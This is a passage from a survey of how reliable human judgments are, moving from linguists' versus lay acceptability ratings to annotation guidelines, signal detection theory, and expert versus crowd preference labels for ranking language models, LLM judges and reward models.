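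Both sides could therefore be right about different judgments. Gross and Culbertson think this would make Devitt's claim less interesting, because linguists mostly use judgments of acceptability as evidence. They claim that knowing more linguistics doesn't explain the difference in consistency between their groups, but they note that they haven't shown linguists and non-linguists to be equally reliable in general. Their least consistent group represents far more speakers than the other three combined.

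### Whether theory distorts judgment

Some critics go further and argue that theory makes linguists worse judges. In *Naive v. expert intuitions*, Dąbrowska (2010) points out that expectations affect observations in other sciences. Observers who expected flatworms to turn their heads in response to light recorded more head turns than observers who didn't. Doctors who know that a patient is getting a real drug rather than a placebo are more likely to record an improvement. She compares a linguist who judges his own example sentences to someone who is both doctor and patient and knows which pill he is taking.

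Repeated exposure to the same sentences may also affect linguists' judgements. Dąbrowska quotes the linguist William Snyder, who wrote that many of his colleagues admit that certain sentences no longer sound wrong to them and that they have memorised the standard judgements.

Others see a linguist's experience as an advantage. Schütze and Sprouse mention Valian's comparison of linguists to wine tasters. A trained taster can detect differences that a casual drinker misses, and a linguist may likewise notice more in a sentence, or be better at ignoring features unrelated to grammar.

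The early comparisons settled little. Devitt cited Spencer's 1973 experiment in favour of linguists, but Spencer herself concluded that non-linguists' judgments were preferable. Her subjects did not confirm the published judgment on about half of the sentences. But as Culbertson and Gross point out, she compared them on each sentence with only one linguist, who had written the article it came from. An error by that linguist, or a peculiarity of his dialect, would count as a disagreement between linguists and non-linguists. She also did not publish the sentences, her full instructions or her definition of grammaticality. Judging from the articles she used, many of the sentences may have needed an unusual context to sound acceptable.

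In 1997, Gordon and Hendrick studied whether a pronoun and a name can refer to the same person. In "Her brother visited Sally at college", the linguists they quote allow "her" to mean Sally, but their non-linguist subjects rejected that reading. Gordon and Hendrick sided with their subjects and rejected a theory based on the linguists' judgments. Culbertson and Gross find this unconvincing as evidence about linguists in general. Gordon and Hendrick tested no group of linguists, and the few they quote don't fully agree. One accepts "His father hates John", where "his" means John's, and another questions it. Much of the gap between the linguists and the subjects also disappeared once Gordon and Hendrick controlled for the sentences surrounding the test items.

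In 1977, Snow and Meijer tested linguists as a group, using Dutch sentences with unusual word orders. The linguists agreed with each other more than the non-linguists did, which gives Devitt some support. However, the two groups' ratings correlated at 0.89, so any influence of theory on these judgments was small. Dąbrowska suspects the influence was small because no major theoretical controversy depended on the sentences, so the linguists had no position to defend.

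### Unusual questions

Dąbrowska therefore chose a construction that has been central to syntactic theory. In "What do you think the witness will say if they don't intervene?", the word "what" belongs with "say", in a later clause. In conversation, such questions follow a narrow pattern. Of 423 examples from a collection of British speech, 90% had "you" as the main subject and 86% had "think" or "say" as the main verb. Linguists' invented examples are much more varied. About half include "that", as in "What do you think that the witness will say", compared with 5% of the spoken ones.

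She asked 38 linguists to rate 72 sentences from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("fine") and compared their ratings with those of 38 English literature students. These are the average ratings for four of the 18 sentence types.

| Type and example | Students | Linguists |
|---|---|---|
| Usual question: "What do you think the witness will say if they don't intervene?" | 4.31 | 4.93 |
| Unusual question: "What would Claire believe that Jo thinks he said at the court hearing?" | 2.54 | 3.95 |
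| Ungrammatical question: "What did you say that works even better?" | 2.50 | 2.28 |
| Wrong verb form: "His cousin doesn't thinks we lied because we were afraid." | 2.41 | 1.82 |

The students rated the unusual questions about as low as the ungrammatical ones, while the linguists rated the unusual ones much higher. Greater leniency alone can't explain this, because it would have raised both ratings, and the linguists rated the ungrammatical questions slightly lower than the students did. The linguists seem to have responded to something in the sentences that mattered less to the students.

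Dąbrowska offers two explanations. The first is that theoretical commitment may have influenced the linguists' ratings. Linguists tend to believe that rules of grammar apply across the board, so if the usual question is grammatical, the unusual one must be too. In that case, they misreport how the sentences sound. The second is that linguists have read so many odd examples that such sentences may have come to sound natural to them. They would then be reporting correctly how the sentences sound, but their English would no longer be typical.

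She also compared 16 generative linguists with 17 who took a cognitive or functional approach, which explains grammar through meaning and use. The two groups differed significantly on only one type of sentence, such as "What did Claire make the claim that she read in a book?" Generative linguists classify these sentences as ungrammatical, yet rated them considerably higher than the other linguists did. If they had been reporting their theory, they should have rated them lower. Exposure explains this result better, because generative linguists discuss these sentences often. In one of Snyder's experiments, ordinary people also became more willing to accept such sentences after reading several, although an earlier study by Kazuko Hiramatsu found no such change.

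However, exposure doesn't explain everything. The linguists still marked down questions with "that", although these are common in the literature they read, and Dąbrowska doesn't choose between her explanations.

The groups also received different instructions. Dąbrowska told the linguists that she already had ratings from ordinary speakers, and asked them to rely as far as possible on their intuitions, not their training. She expected this to make the two groups more alike, but several linguists told her they found the instruction extremely difficult to follow. If experts can't set their knowledge aside when asked, an instruction to "judge as an ordinary reader would" may not produce the labels a developer wants.

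Gross and Culbertson suggest that some or all of her students may have resembled their own least consistent group, which would provide a third explanation. Anyone who marks a sentence down because there is a better way to say it will give a low rating to "What would Claire believe that Jo thinks he said at the court hearing?", even if they could imagine someone saying it. The groups also differed in age and education, and the experiment can't separate all these causes.

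### Checking published judgments on a large scale

To find out how often linguists' published judgments fail to replicate, Jon Sprouse and Diogo Almeida tested 469 data points from an introductory syntax textbook on 440 people without training in linguistics. Schütze and Sprouse report that at most 2% of the textbook's judgments failed.

Textbook authors may choose unusually clear examples. Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013), in *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*, therefore drew 296 sentence types at random from articles that a leading journal, *Linguistic Inquiry*, published between 2001 and 2010. They tested these on 936 people using three rating tasks. The results matched the published judgments 95% of the time, plus or minus five percentage points. FORRT's replication database lists one repeat of the study, by Mahowald and colleagues in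 2016, as successful. The repeat also confirmed that some published contrasts are very large while others are small or nonexistent.

This is much better agreement than Spencer found, so theory probably has not badly distorted the published evidence as a whole. But it also gives Devitt little support. If linguists regularly heard differences that other speakers miss, other speakers should have disagreed with many of their judgments.

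This result is possible even though the people in the least consistent group agreed so little with each other, because these studies combine many people's answers and individual quirks tend to cancel out. Fairly small groups can be enough, especially if people only have to say which of two sentences is better. Sprouse and Almeida calculated that 11 people making this choice would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in 95% of the 48 textbook contrasts they examined. If people instead rated sentences numerically relative to a reference sentence, 35 would be needed.

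Having raters choose between two sentences also removes much of the effect of their different thresholds for calling a sentence acceptable. Schütze and Sprouse observe that many of the known differences between linguists and other people are in how high they rate sentences, not in which sentences they rate higher. Theories of grammar mostly depend on which sentences are rated higher. Schütze and Sprouse know of no study that has established why the two groups differ, or shown that the differences would lead to major changes in theory.

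This is good news for preference labelling only where raters are like native speakers judging their own language, in that they already have the necessary knowledge and their mistakes vary from person to person.

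## One stated criterion or many points of view

Combining many people's answers cancels out individual quirks only if everyone answers the same question. Some researchers therefore want instructions to set one criterion, so that all raters measure the same property. Others want raters to apply their own standards, to learn how people differ.

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls these approaches prescriptive and descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply one belief that the guidelines spell out, whether or not they share it. In descriptive annotation, each rater reports their own belief, as in a survey. The terms come from linguistics, where a prescriptive grammar sets out how people should speak and a descriptive one records how they do.

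Röttger and colleagues mostly discuss hate speech, but they apply the distinction to all annotation. For the two answers about ice, "Which contains fewer factual errors?" is a prescriptive question, provided the guidelines define what counts as an error, while "Which would you rather receive?" is descriptive. Someone who enjoys the graceful paragraph can truthfully choose it in answer to the second question, even if he knows that the remark about freezing liquids is false.

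### Uses and limits

The case for prescriptive annotation is clearest at a social media company, which needs a model that applies its policy and can't get one from labels that record moderators' personal opinions. Facebook's moderators, for example, worked from 300 pages of guidelines, which a whistleblower made public in 2021. Disagreement is also useful, because it means that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap, and the company can correct either. Outsiders who read the guidelines can see which belief the labels encode and object to it.

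But someone has to choose the belief that the guidelines express, and may ignore minorities in doing so. No guidelines cover every case, so raters still sometimes use their own judgment. The labels also reveal little about what the raters themselves think, let alone what the public thinks.

Guidelines can also make raters agree on the wrong thing. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) retell a story about UCLA researchers who sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers worked hard to make their raters agree and succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime series full of fights. Kraus and Kroll conclude that any exhaustive definition of a concept like violence loses touch with what people mean by it, and that developers should rely more on raters' everyday understanding.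 The story is a clear case of high consistency without accuracy, though one anecdote doesn't show how often this happens.

Descriptive data can show who disagrees with whom. Röttger and colleagues cite work in which raters who weren't Black were more likely to call African American English toxic. In another study, people in eight countries differed widely over sexually explicit language but all considered support for mass murder very harmful. A developer can use such data to train a model to predict the whole spread of answers, or the answers of a particular group, but the data are a poor basis for training a model to behave in one specified way.

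Preference data meant to represent many points of view also have to meet the standards of a survey. The developer must decide whose views the data should represent and recruit dozens or hundreds of those people for each item. One of the toxicity studies had 641 raters, but they judged only 15 texts. The three to five raters per pair in HelpSteer2-Preference are far too few for this purpose. If 70% of a population prefer one answer, most members of a random panel of five will still favour the other about one time in six.

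Careless raters are harder to detect too, because an unusual label may be a sincere opinion. Röttger and colleagues therefore argue that kappa does not measure the quality of descriptive data, and at best measures how subjective the task is.

They also object to reducing descriptive labels to one answer by majority vote, because this discards the differences the developer set out to record. An ordinary reward model has a similar defect. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 70–30 split becomes a reward gap of about 0.85, which reflects the size of the majority but not which raters belonged to it.

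### Whose disagreement is worth keeping

Perspectivism is the view that datasets should keep raters' differing judgments. Not all of its supporters want to keep every disagreement. Kraus and Kroll think the choice depends on the task. If raters count how often the name "Susan" appears in a document, there is one right number, and any other answer is a mistake. If they identify what an unclear picture shows, some reasonable disagreement will remain. If they identify sexist or political language, they have to draw on their own beliefs and experience, and Kraus and Kroll would preserve their differences. Even then, Kraus and Kroll reject the proposal to treat every response as equally valid, because raters also get tired or misread the question.

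A single task can contain easy and contested items. Kraus and Kroll imagine raters separating factual statements about religion from evaluative ones. They expect nearly everyone to call "Easter is a Christian holiday" factual, but they expect a split, related to where the raters live and who they are, over a sentence that expresses pity for some men and ends with "Bless them!"

*From Disagreement to Understanding* (Jayaweera and Dorr, 2025) takes a perspectivist position on natural language inference, in which raters decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. "John likes Mary" seems to contradict "John doesn't know Mary", but both sentences can be true if Mary is a celebrity whom John admires from afar. Because "likes" allows either reading, Jayaweera and Dorr want a model to represent both readings.

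Jayaweera and Dorr regard disagreement caused by vague guidelines as a flaw in the task that clearer instructions can usually remove. In some items, for example, the second sentence is a question. A question is neither true nor false, so raters have to guess what statement it stands for. If two raters guess differently, their disagreement doesn't reveal two points of view about the text.

### When nobody states the criterion

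A developer who asks only which answer is "better" hasn't told raters whether to apply a particular standard or report their own preference. Röttger and colleagues call the result an "undesirable middle ground", because the labels neither reflect one belief consistently nor record a range of beliefs that anyone can interpret. They say that most language datasets are like this, but in their own selective review of 11 datasets on abusive language, only two fit neither approach clearly. In one of those two, raters received 11 detailed criteria for hate speech, but one criterion was whether a post used a "problematic" hashtag, and each rater had to decide what was problematic.

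An invented example shows how much damage an unstated criterion can do. Let output A be the correct sentence about ice and output B the graceful paragraph with the error. Suppose that 90% of raters would choose A if the developer asked which answer is more accurate, and 30% would choose it if the developer asked which they would rather receive. The developer asks only which is better. One third of the raters take this as a question about accuracy and two thirds as a question about what they would like to receive. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the share choosing A is

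0.9 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5

The reward model learns to score A and B equally, although each question alone has a clear winner. The next table gives the results for other mixtures of the two readings.

| Raters who take "better" to mean "more accurate" | Share choosing A | Reward of A minus reward of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | −0.85 |
| One third | 50% | 0 |
| Two thirds | 70% | +0.85 |
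| All | 90% | +2.20 |

The raters have the same opinions of the two answers in every row. Only their reading of one word changes, and that changes which answer wins. Two suppliers who trained their raters differently could therefore deliver opposite results even if their raters were equally good.

Hiring more raters makes the developer much more certain that the vote is tied, but doesn't help answer either question. The standard error of the share choosing A is five percentage points with 100 raters and half a point with 10,000.

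A developer could not find the cause by checking how often raters agree. Two randomly chosen raters would agree 82% of the time if both judged accuracy, and 58% of the time if both chose the answer they would rather receive. With a mixture of the two criteria, they agree 50% of the time, the same as if everyone tossed a coin. The developer might well conclude that the outputs are too similar to compare and discard the pair, much as Wang and colleagues discarded pairs whose average verdict rounded to zero.

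Such labels are hard to repair afterwards. Jayaweera and Dorr know of no established method for separating disagreements caused by ambiguous text from those caused by vague guidelines or by the raters. They add that people sometimes give the same label while reading a text differently, so even unanimous labels can conceal the problem.

The developer could avoid this by asking each question separately. A would then lead by about 2.2 in one set of labels and trail by 0.85 in the other. Someone would still have to decide how much accuracy matters compared with readers' enjoyment, but they would know what each number meant.

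### Tests of wording

This remedy works only if raters judge something different when the instructions change. Röttger and colleagues tested the effect of instructions by having 60 British crowdworkers label 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They used only posts on which three earlier raters had split two to one, and assigned the new raters at random to three groups of 20.

One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another group decided whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. They had detailed guidelines and were asked to disregard their personal feelings. The control group also judged posts against the criteria, but had only a short definition of hate speech as abusive posts aimed at a protected group or its members.

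Kappa was 0.78 for raters with detailed guidelines, 0.20 for those who gave personal opinions, and 0.15 for the control group, although raw agreement in the control group was 72.5%. The control group had a definition, but it left raters to decide what "abusive" meant. The posts that divided them didn't differ systematically from those that divided the opinion group. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little guidance tend to apply their own views even when they have a definition.

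The control group's prompt also left out the request to disregard personal feelings, which may explain some of the difference. The researchers had picked posts that were hard to agree on, so the guidelines could improve agreement more than they could have on obvious cases. The experiment measured consistency, so it doesn't show that the guidelines defined hate speech well.

Linguists have found smaller effects when they changed only a few sentences of the instructions. According to Schütze and Sprouse, Cowart (1997) compared two sets of instructions in *Experimental Syntax*. In one, of the usual kind, people were told to go by their sense of what a native speaker would say. In the other, they were told to judge whether sentences were well formed for an undergraduate term paper. Ratings differed significantly for one type of sentence, but the overall pattern was much the same. Cowart advised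 controlling the test sentences carefully, since experimenters have little control over how people respond to them.

These results are compatible because Cowart compared average ratings, while Röttger and colleagues measured how much individuals agreed. Guidelines can make individuals' ratings much more alike without changing the average much. In the hate speech experiment, a two-line definition also made little difference.

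### Grammatical or acceptable

Langsford, Stephens and colleagues (2019) tested whether different instructions lead ordinary speakers to judge different properties (*In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments*). They asked people recruited online to rate one block of 30 sentences for grammaticality and another block of 30 for acceptability. The order of the blocks was random, and nobody saw the same sentence twice.

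Langsford and colleagues defined grammaticality as whether a sentence followed the rules of English, even if it was ugly or made no sense, and acceptability as how natural it sounded. Participants had to pass a short quiz on these definitions before starting. Even so, 108 of the 324 then gave an unexpected answer to at least one of two easy test sentences, such as by failing to reject "Him would have been fired." The researchers excluded these people and some others, which left 189.

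They chose sentences that linguists consider most likely to separate the two properties. Centre-embedded sentences, like the one about the mouse, the cat and the dog, are supposed to be grammatical but unacceptable. Agreement errors are supposed to be ungrammatical but acceptable. People often write sentences like "The slogan on the posters are offensive" because the plural "posters" is next to the verb, and readers often don't notice the error. They also included comparisons like "More people have been to Russia than I have." These are some of the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 5.

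| Sentence type | Rated for acceptability | Rated for grammaticality |
|---|---|---|
| Complete centre-embedded sentences | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Agreement errors, plural then singular noun | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Agreement errors, singular then plural noun | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Faulty comparisons | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Correct comparisons | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Correct singular agreement | 4.4 | 4.5 |

The wording affected the ratings. When people judged grammaticality rather than acceptability, they were harsher on agreement errors and more lenient on centre-embedded sentences, as linguists would expect. They also used the ends of the scale more, in 48% of their answers compared with 31% for acceptability. But they still gave centre-embedded sentences very low ratings for grammaticality. They also rated the faulty comparisons higher for grammaticality than for acceptability, although linguists regard these as ungrammatical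 and people had been asked to look for broken rules.

The ratings of different sentences moved in opposite directions, which may suggest that people were judging two properties. Langsford and colleagues checked this with a state-trace analysis, plotting the acceptability ratings of 15 sentence types against their grammaticality ratings. If both ratings reflect a single property, a type with more of it should be rated at least as high on both questions, so the points should fall on one line that can bend but never turns down. If people are judging two properties, some types should rank higher than others on one question but lower on the other, so no such line would fit all the points.

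A nonlinear relation between the two sets of ratings can explain why some sentences' ratings rose and others' fell, even if everyone judged the same property. Suppose every sentence has a single degree of well-formedness, and people asked about grammaticality give lower ratings than the other group in the middle of the scale and higher ones towards both ends. Sentences with agreement errors, which are in the middle, would then get lower ratings, and centre-embedded sentences, which are near the bottom, would get higher ones.

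The real points did not fall exactly on one line, so the researchers simulated many experiments in which only one property existed to see how often chance alone would produce departures that large. It did so in 18% of the simulations (p = 0.18), too often to rule out a single property.

This is weak evidence that there is only one property. In the researchers' simulations, the test usually detected two properties if the correlation between them was below 0.9, but often missed them if it was higher. In the table, faulty comparisons and one type of agreement error both averaged 3.0 for acceptability, but scored 3.3 and 2.4 respectively for grammaticality. A single line can fit both only if it rises almost vertically between them. The labels on the buttons may account for some of the difference, because people rated how sure they were that a sentence was grammatical in one task and how acceptable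 it was in the other.

The experiment shows that a change in ratings doesn't prove a change in criterion. It also suggests a better test, in which raters would judge many pairs of outputs under the two questions about ice. If they often judged one answer more accurate but would rather receive the other, a single underlying quality could not easily explain their choices.

### Measuring threshold and sensitivity separately

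Langsford and colleagues suggest that people asked about grammaticality may have judged the same property with more caution and less random variation. In that case, the instruction changed their threshold, not their criterion. Signal detection theory can measure a threshold separately from the ability to tell good items from bad. Huang and Ferreira (2020), in *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments*, explain how to apply it to judgments about language.

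They reanalysed an experiment in which 20 English speakers judged 60 words ending in "-er". Linguistic theory predicts that 30 of them should be acceptable, such as "runner", and 30 unacceptable, such as "arriver". Across all speakers, that makes 600 judgments of each kind. People accepted 526 of the first kind, or 88%, and 269 of the second, or 45%. Huang and Ferreira call these shares the hit rate, H, and the false alarm rate, F, and use them to calculate two numbers:

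d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. Here z(H) is 1.158 and z(F) is −0.130.

Sensitivity (d′) measures how well people distinguish the two kinds of item. It is 1.288 here and would be 0 if they accepted both kinds equally often. The threshold (c) is 0 if people wrongly reject good items as often as they wrongly accept bad ones, positive if they are strict and negative if they are lenient. It is −0.514 here, so these speakers tended to accept words when in doubt.

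In another experiment, 36 people judged phrases such as "the fallen leaf". Their d′ was 0.847 and their c was 0.354, which indicates strict judging. People may be lenient about one kind of item and strict about another. Alternatively, the phrases may all have sounded a little odd, which would make judges reject more of them and raise c even if their standard had not changed.

In an invented example, two raters check the same 200 model outputs, of which 100 are sound and 100 contain a factual error. The strict rater accepts 69 of the sound answers and 16 of the flawed ones. The lenient rater accepts 84 and 31. Both are right about 153 of the 200 answers, and both have a d′ of 1.49. They differ only in c, which is 0.25 for the strict rater and −0.25 for the lenient one. They will still disagree about many answers, and a developer who saw only their kappa might wrongly suspect that one of them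 knows less. Clearer instructions about borderline cases could bring their labels together, even if neither rater learned any new facts.

A developer could test instructions the same way, by having similar groups of raters check the same answers under differently worded instructions. If one group rejected answers only when sure of an error and the other rejected them on suspicion, c should differ and d′ should stay about the same. If one wording led raters to look up more claims, d′ should rise.

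These calculations require an answer key. Huang and Ferreira took theirs from linguistic theory, and if the theory is wrong about a word, they will count a speaker's correct judgement of it as an error. A developer can make a key for factual errors by planting them, but cannot make one for judging which of two poems is better.

Even with a good answer key, a low d′ doesn't show whether raters lacked the knowledge to spot the errors or thought they were being asked to judge style.

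## How much the choice of raters changes labels, rankings and trained models

Developers who can't tell whether their raters lack knowledge or misread the task might first check whether hiring different raters would change the labels. Jha (2026) checked this in *Whose Gold?*, using labels that experts and crowdworkers had given to the same pairs of outputs. The paper is an August 2026 preprint by a single independent researcher, who plans to release the code once a journal or conference accepts the paper, so other researchers have had little chance to check the calculations.

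### The same outputs, two pools of raters

Jha's main dataset, MultiPref, contains 10,461 comparisons between outputs of six language models. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair on a five-point scale. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) describe all 227 raters as crowdworkers, so the gap in knowledge between the two groups may be smaller than the one between, say, a doctor and a patient.

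The second dataset consists of 3,355 human votes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 test questions. Jha used the 292 comparisons that both the benchmark's authors and recruited experts had judged. Because neither group consists of lay raters, this data can show how much two informed groups differ but can't show what expertise adds.

Jha also tried two other datasets without success. PRISM had only one rater per conversation, and HelpSteer2 had combined scores with no record of who gave them.

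When a pool has only two raters and they disagree, as the two experts in MultiPref did on 50.1% of items, a tie-breaking rule has to supply the pool's label. That rule can create differences between pools. Suppose both crowdworkers choose the graceful paragraph about ice, but the experts split between it and the correct sentence. If the sentence is output A and the rule favours A, the experts' label goes to the sentence. The item then counts as a reversal between experts and crowd, although three of the four raters chose the paragraph.

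Jha's main analysis avoids this by using only the 2,885 items (27.6% of the total) on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. Experts and crowdworkers gave different labels on 23.6% of these items. They chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the items, and in the other disagreements one group called a tie. On the 246 MT-Bench comparisons where both groups were unanimous, the labels differed on 30.5% and the groups chose opposite winners on 8.5%.

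The next table shows the results on MultiPref under other rules. Under "A, B, tie", when the two raters in a pool disagree, the label is A if either chose A, and B otherwise.

| Treatment of split pools | Labels differ | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the item out | 23.6% | 9.2% |
| Call it a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% |
| B, tie, A | 36.6% | 9.4% |
| A, tie, B | 49.8% | 16.8% |
| A, B, tie | 44.9% | 29.8% |

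If every split pool counts as a tie, two pools can name opposite winners only where both are unanimous. The 2.5% and the 9.2% are therefore the same reversals, about 265, divided by different totals. The 29.8% results mostly from counting split pools as ties. Jha calls 9.2% a floor because people tend to be unanimous about easier items. That is plausible as a claim about how larger pools would judge the harder items, but when the two raters in a pool disagree, the pool has no winner to reverse.

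### Expertise or ordinary disagreement

These figures don't yet show that expertise makes a difference. Suppose the experts and the crowd were the same kind of people, and each rater independently had an 80% chance of choosing the more popular output in a pair. Two raters in the same pool would both choose it 64% of the time and both choose the other output 4% of the time, so they would agree 68% of the time. Both pools would be unanimous on 46% of items (0.68 × 0.68), and they would unanimously choose opposite outputs on 5% (2 × 0.64 × 0.04). That is 11% of the items on which both pools were unanimous, slightly more than the 9.2% in MultiPref.

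Jha doesn't report a simple control that would help show whether expertise explains any of the 9.2%. Each item has two expert raters and two crowdworkers, so Jha could split them into two mixed pairs, each with one expert and one crowdworker, and compare the pairs. If the mixed pairs contradicted each other as often as the experts contradicted the crowd, expertise would explain none of the 9.2%.

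The choice of raters can also matter for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent raters from RLHF data on harmful content. This reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved the average rating by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

### Why six models kept their places

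Jha ranked the six MultiPref models by how often they won, once with the experts' labels and once with the crowd's. The two rankings were identical, as were the two MT-Bench rankings. Reversals mostly cancel out in a ranking, because a model that loses one comparison when the raters change will probably gain another. Four of the five treatments in the table left the MultiPref order unchanged. The exception, "A, tie, B", displaced four of the six models. Jha attributes this to the raters choosing B 1.78 times as often as A, since the mirror-image rule displaced none.

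Replacing the experts with the crowd changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about one point, given roughly 3,500 comparisons per model and labels that differed at random as often as they did under Jha's own rule ("A, B, tie"). The two pools probably favour somewhat different models, but the effect is small.

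Two neighbouring models trade places if the difference between their shifts is larger than the gap between them and points the right way. Jha puts the standard deviation of that difference at 2.6 points. If it follows a bell curve,

P(swap) = Φ(−gap / 2.6)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For a gap of 0.8 points, 0.8 / 2.6 is 0.31, and the chance of a swap is 38%. For a gap of 4.3 points, it is 5%. The gaps in the MultiPref ranking were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points, so the closest pair was rather lucky to keep its order.

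A longer ranking is less stable because more models share the same range. Six models spread evenly over the 20 points between the best and the worst would be 4 points apart, and Jha puts the chance of at least one swap at 28%. With ten models, the gap would be 2.2 points and the chance 86%, and with twenty models the chance would be 99.97%.

Jha trusts these estimates partly because repeatedly resampling the real items also displaced at least one model 28% of the time. But the real models weren't evenly spaced. The formula gives about 60% for their actual gaps if each pair of neighbours is treated as independent, so the match at 28% looks like a coincidence. The standard deviation would have to be about 1.2 points instead of 2.6 for the formula to give 28% with the actual gaps. The chance of a swap would then be about 25% for ten evenly spaced models and 98% for twenty, which makes the original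 estimate for ten doubtful but still supports the one for twenty. A swap may also be as minor as the eleventh and twelfth models trading places.

Removing a few votes can change which model leads a public leaderboard. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for small sets of votes whose removal would do this. On Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), removing two of 57,477 votes was enough. Both were votes for much weaker models over one version of GPT-4, and without them that version overtook another version of GPT-4 to take first place. On MT-Bench, changing the leader took the removal of 92 of 3,355 votes.

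Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more stable because it uses expert raters and carefully written questions, but they didn't test this. When a language model judged the MT-Bench outputs instead, changing the leader still took 40 of 2,400 votes (1.7%), compared with at most 0.3% on the crowdsourced leaderboards they examined. Much of the stability must therefore come from something other than human expertise, such as the questions or the wide gaps between only six models.

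*Experts, Errors, and Context*, a 2021 study of human evaluation of machine translation, found that crowdworkers and professional translators ranked translation systems quite differently. The professionals also marked and graded individual errors, so the rating method changed along with the raters.

### Language models as judges

Anyone who uses a label on a single item can't rely on differences between raters cancelling out. Developers often defend an LLM judge, a language model used in place of a human rater, by reporting how often it agrees with people. Jha tested whether that agreement rate depends on which people they ask.

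Three openly available models each judged the same kind of sample, 2,500 MultiPref comparisons. They rated every pair in both orders on the raters' five-point scale. The table covers the comparisons on which a model gave the same verdict in both orders.

| Judge | Items | Agreed with experts | Agreed with crowd | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 1,383 | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points |
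| Qwen3.6-27B | 1,884 | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 1,904 | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points |

All three agreed more with the crowd, and none of the 95% confidence intervals included zero. However, Jha had committed before the study to a different main measure, which combined the verdicts from both orders and covered all the items. On that measure, the differences were 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of the three intervals touched zero.

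An earlier run of the second judge, with half as many items, also failed to meet the standard Jha had set beforehand. It gave a difference of 3.2 points towards the crowd, with an interval from 7.3 points towards the crowd to 1.2 towards the experts. The result met the standard once Jha doubled the sample to match the first judge's. Enlarging a sample after a disappointing result makes a false positive more likely, although the third judge, from a different company, gave a result in the same direction.

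Jha first attributed the results to random errors in the judges' answers, which could hide part of their lean towards the crowd. If so, judges with fewer errors should show a stronger lean. But the judge that reversed its verdicts most often when the order of the outputs changed (on 44.6% of items, compared with 24.5% and 23.7% for the others) had the strongest lean. Jha withdrew the explanation and now regards this opposite pattern as the best clue to the cause. It is weak evidence, because on the measure chosen in advance the judge with the 24.5% reversal rate had the strongest lean.

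Developers may also have trained these judges on crowdworkers' labels, but Jha had no record of the training data and couldn't test this. Or the experts' labels may be harder to match. If two experts disagree more often than two crowdworkers do, the experts' combined label will be noisier, and any judge will tend to agree with it less. Jha doesn't report how often two crowdworkers disagreed.

The choice of raters mattered less than some details of the set-up. When Jha kept the prompt the same but asked a judge for just a number instead of a structured answer, the judge gave the same verdict as before on only 47.2% of 500 items.

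Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, found that an older judge, GPT-4, favoured lay users' choices over experts' more strongly. They wrote 25 prompts about diet and 25 about mental health, and had ten dietitians or ten clinical psychologists choose the better of two answers to each. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60% of the time, but with lay users 80% of the time. The experts agreed with each other more often than with GPT-4, 75% of the time in dietetics and 72% in mental health. But with 25 prompts in each field, the gap between GPT-4's agreement with experts and with lay users is only four or five items. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by four percentage points, or one item.

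Results from law are mixed. In *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), most models answered questions about contracts more like lay people than like legal professionals. In *LEXam* (2025), a group of LLM judges scored 50 law-exam answers, and their scores were at least as close to the average of two legal experts' scores as a third expert's were. LEXam had no lay raters, so the judges might have matched lay raters even better. But the result is evidence that a judge can lean towards lay opinion and still match experts.

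### Reward models

Jha did not train any reward models but expects them to be affected too, because they learn from labels on individual items. This argument is weaker for reward models than for judges, because a reward model learns patterns from thousands of labels, so random differences partly cancel out, as they do in a ranking. If 80% of raters prefer one output to another, the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a lead of 1.39. If 9.2% of the labels are then reversed at random, its share falls to 74.5% and its lead to 1.07, but the labels still favour it. The damage is greater when one pool's labels differ in a consistent direction, as they would if lay raters regularly favoured polished answers with errors in them.

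A short search of recent preprints found no study that trained one reward model on experts' labels and another on lay raters' labels of the same pairs. Several studies make similar comparisons, but each also changes something other than the raters.

The most recent study is *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), by Driss, Frick and colleagues, some of whom work at Arena. They trained a small reward model on 155,577 votes by Arena users and tested it on science, mathematics and coding comparisons. Qualified raters had labelled some of these comparisons, and automatic checks of the answers had labelled the rest. The researchers then calculated how giving each Arena vote slightly more weight would change the model's errors on a separate set of such comparisons, adjusted the weights accordingly, and repeated the process.

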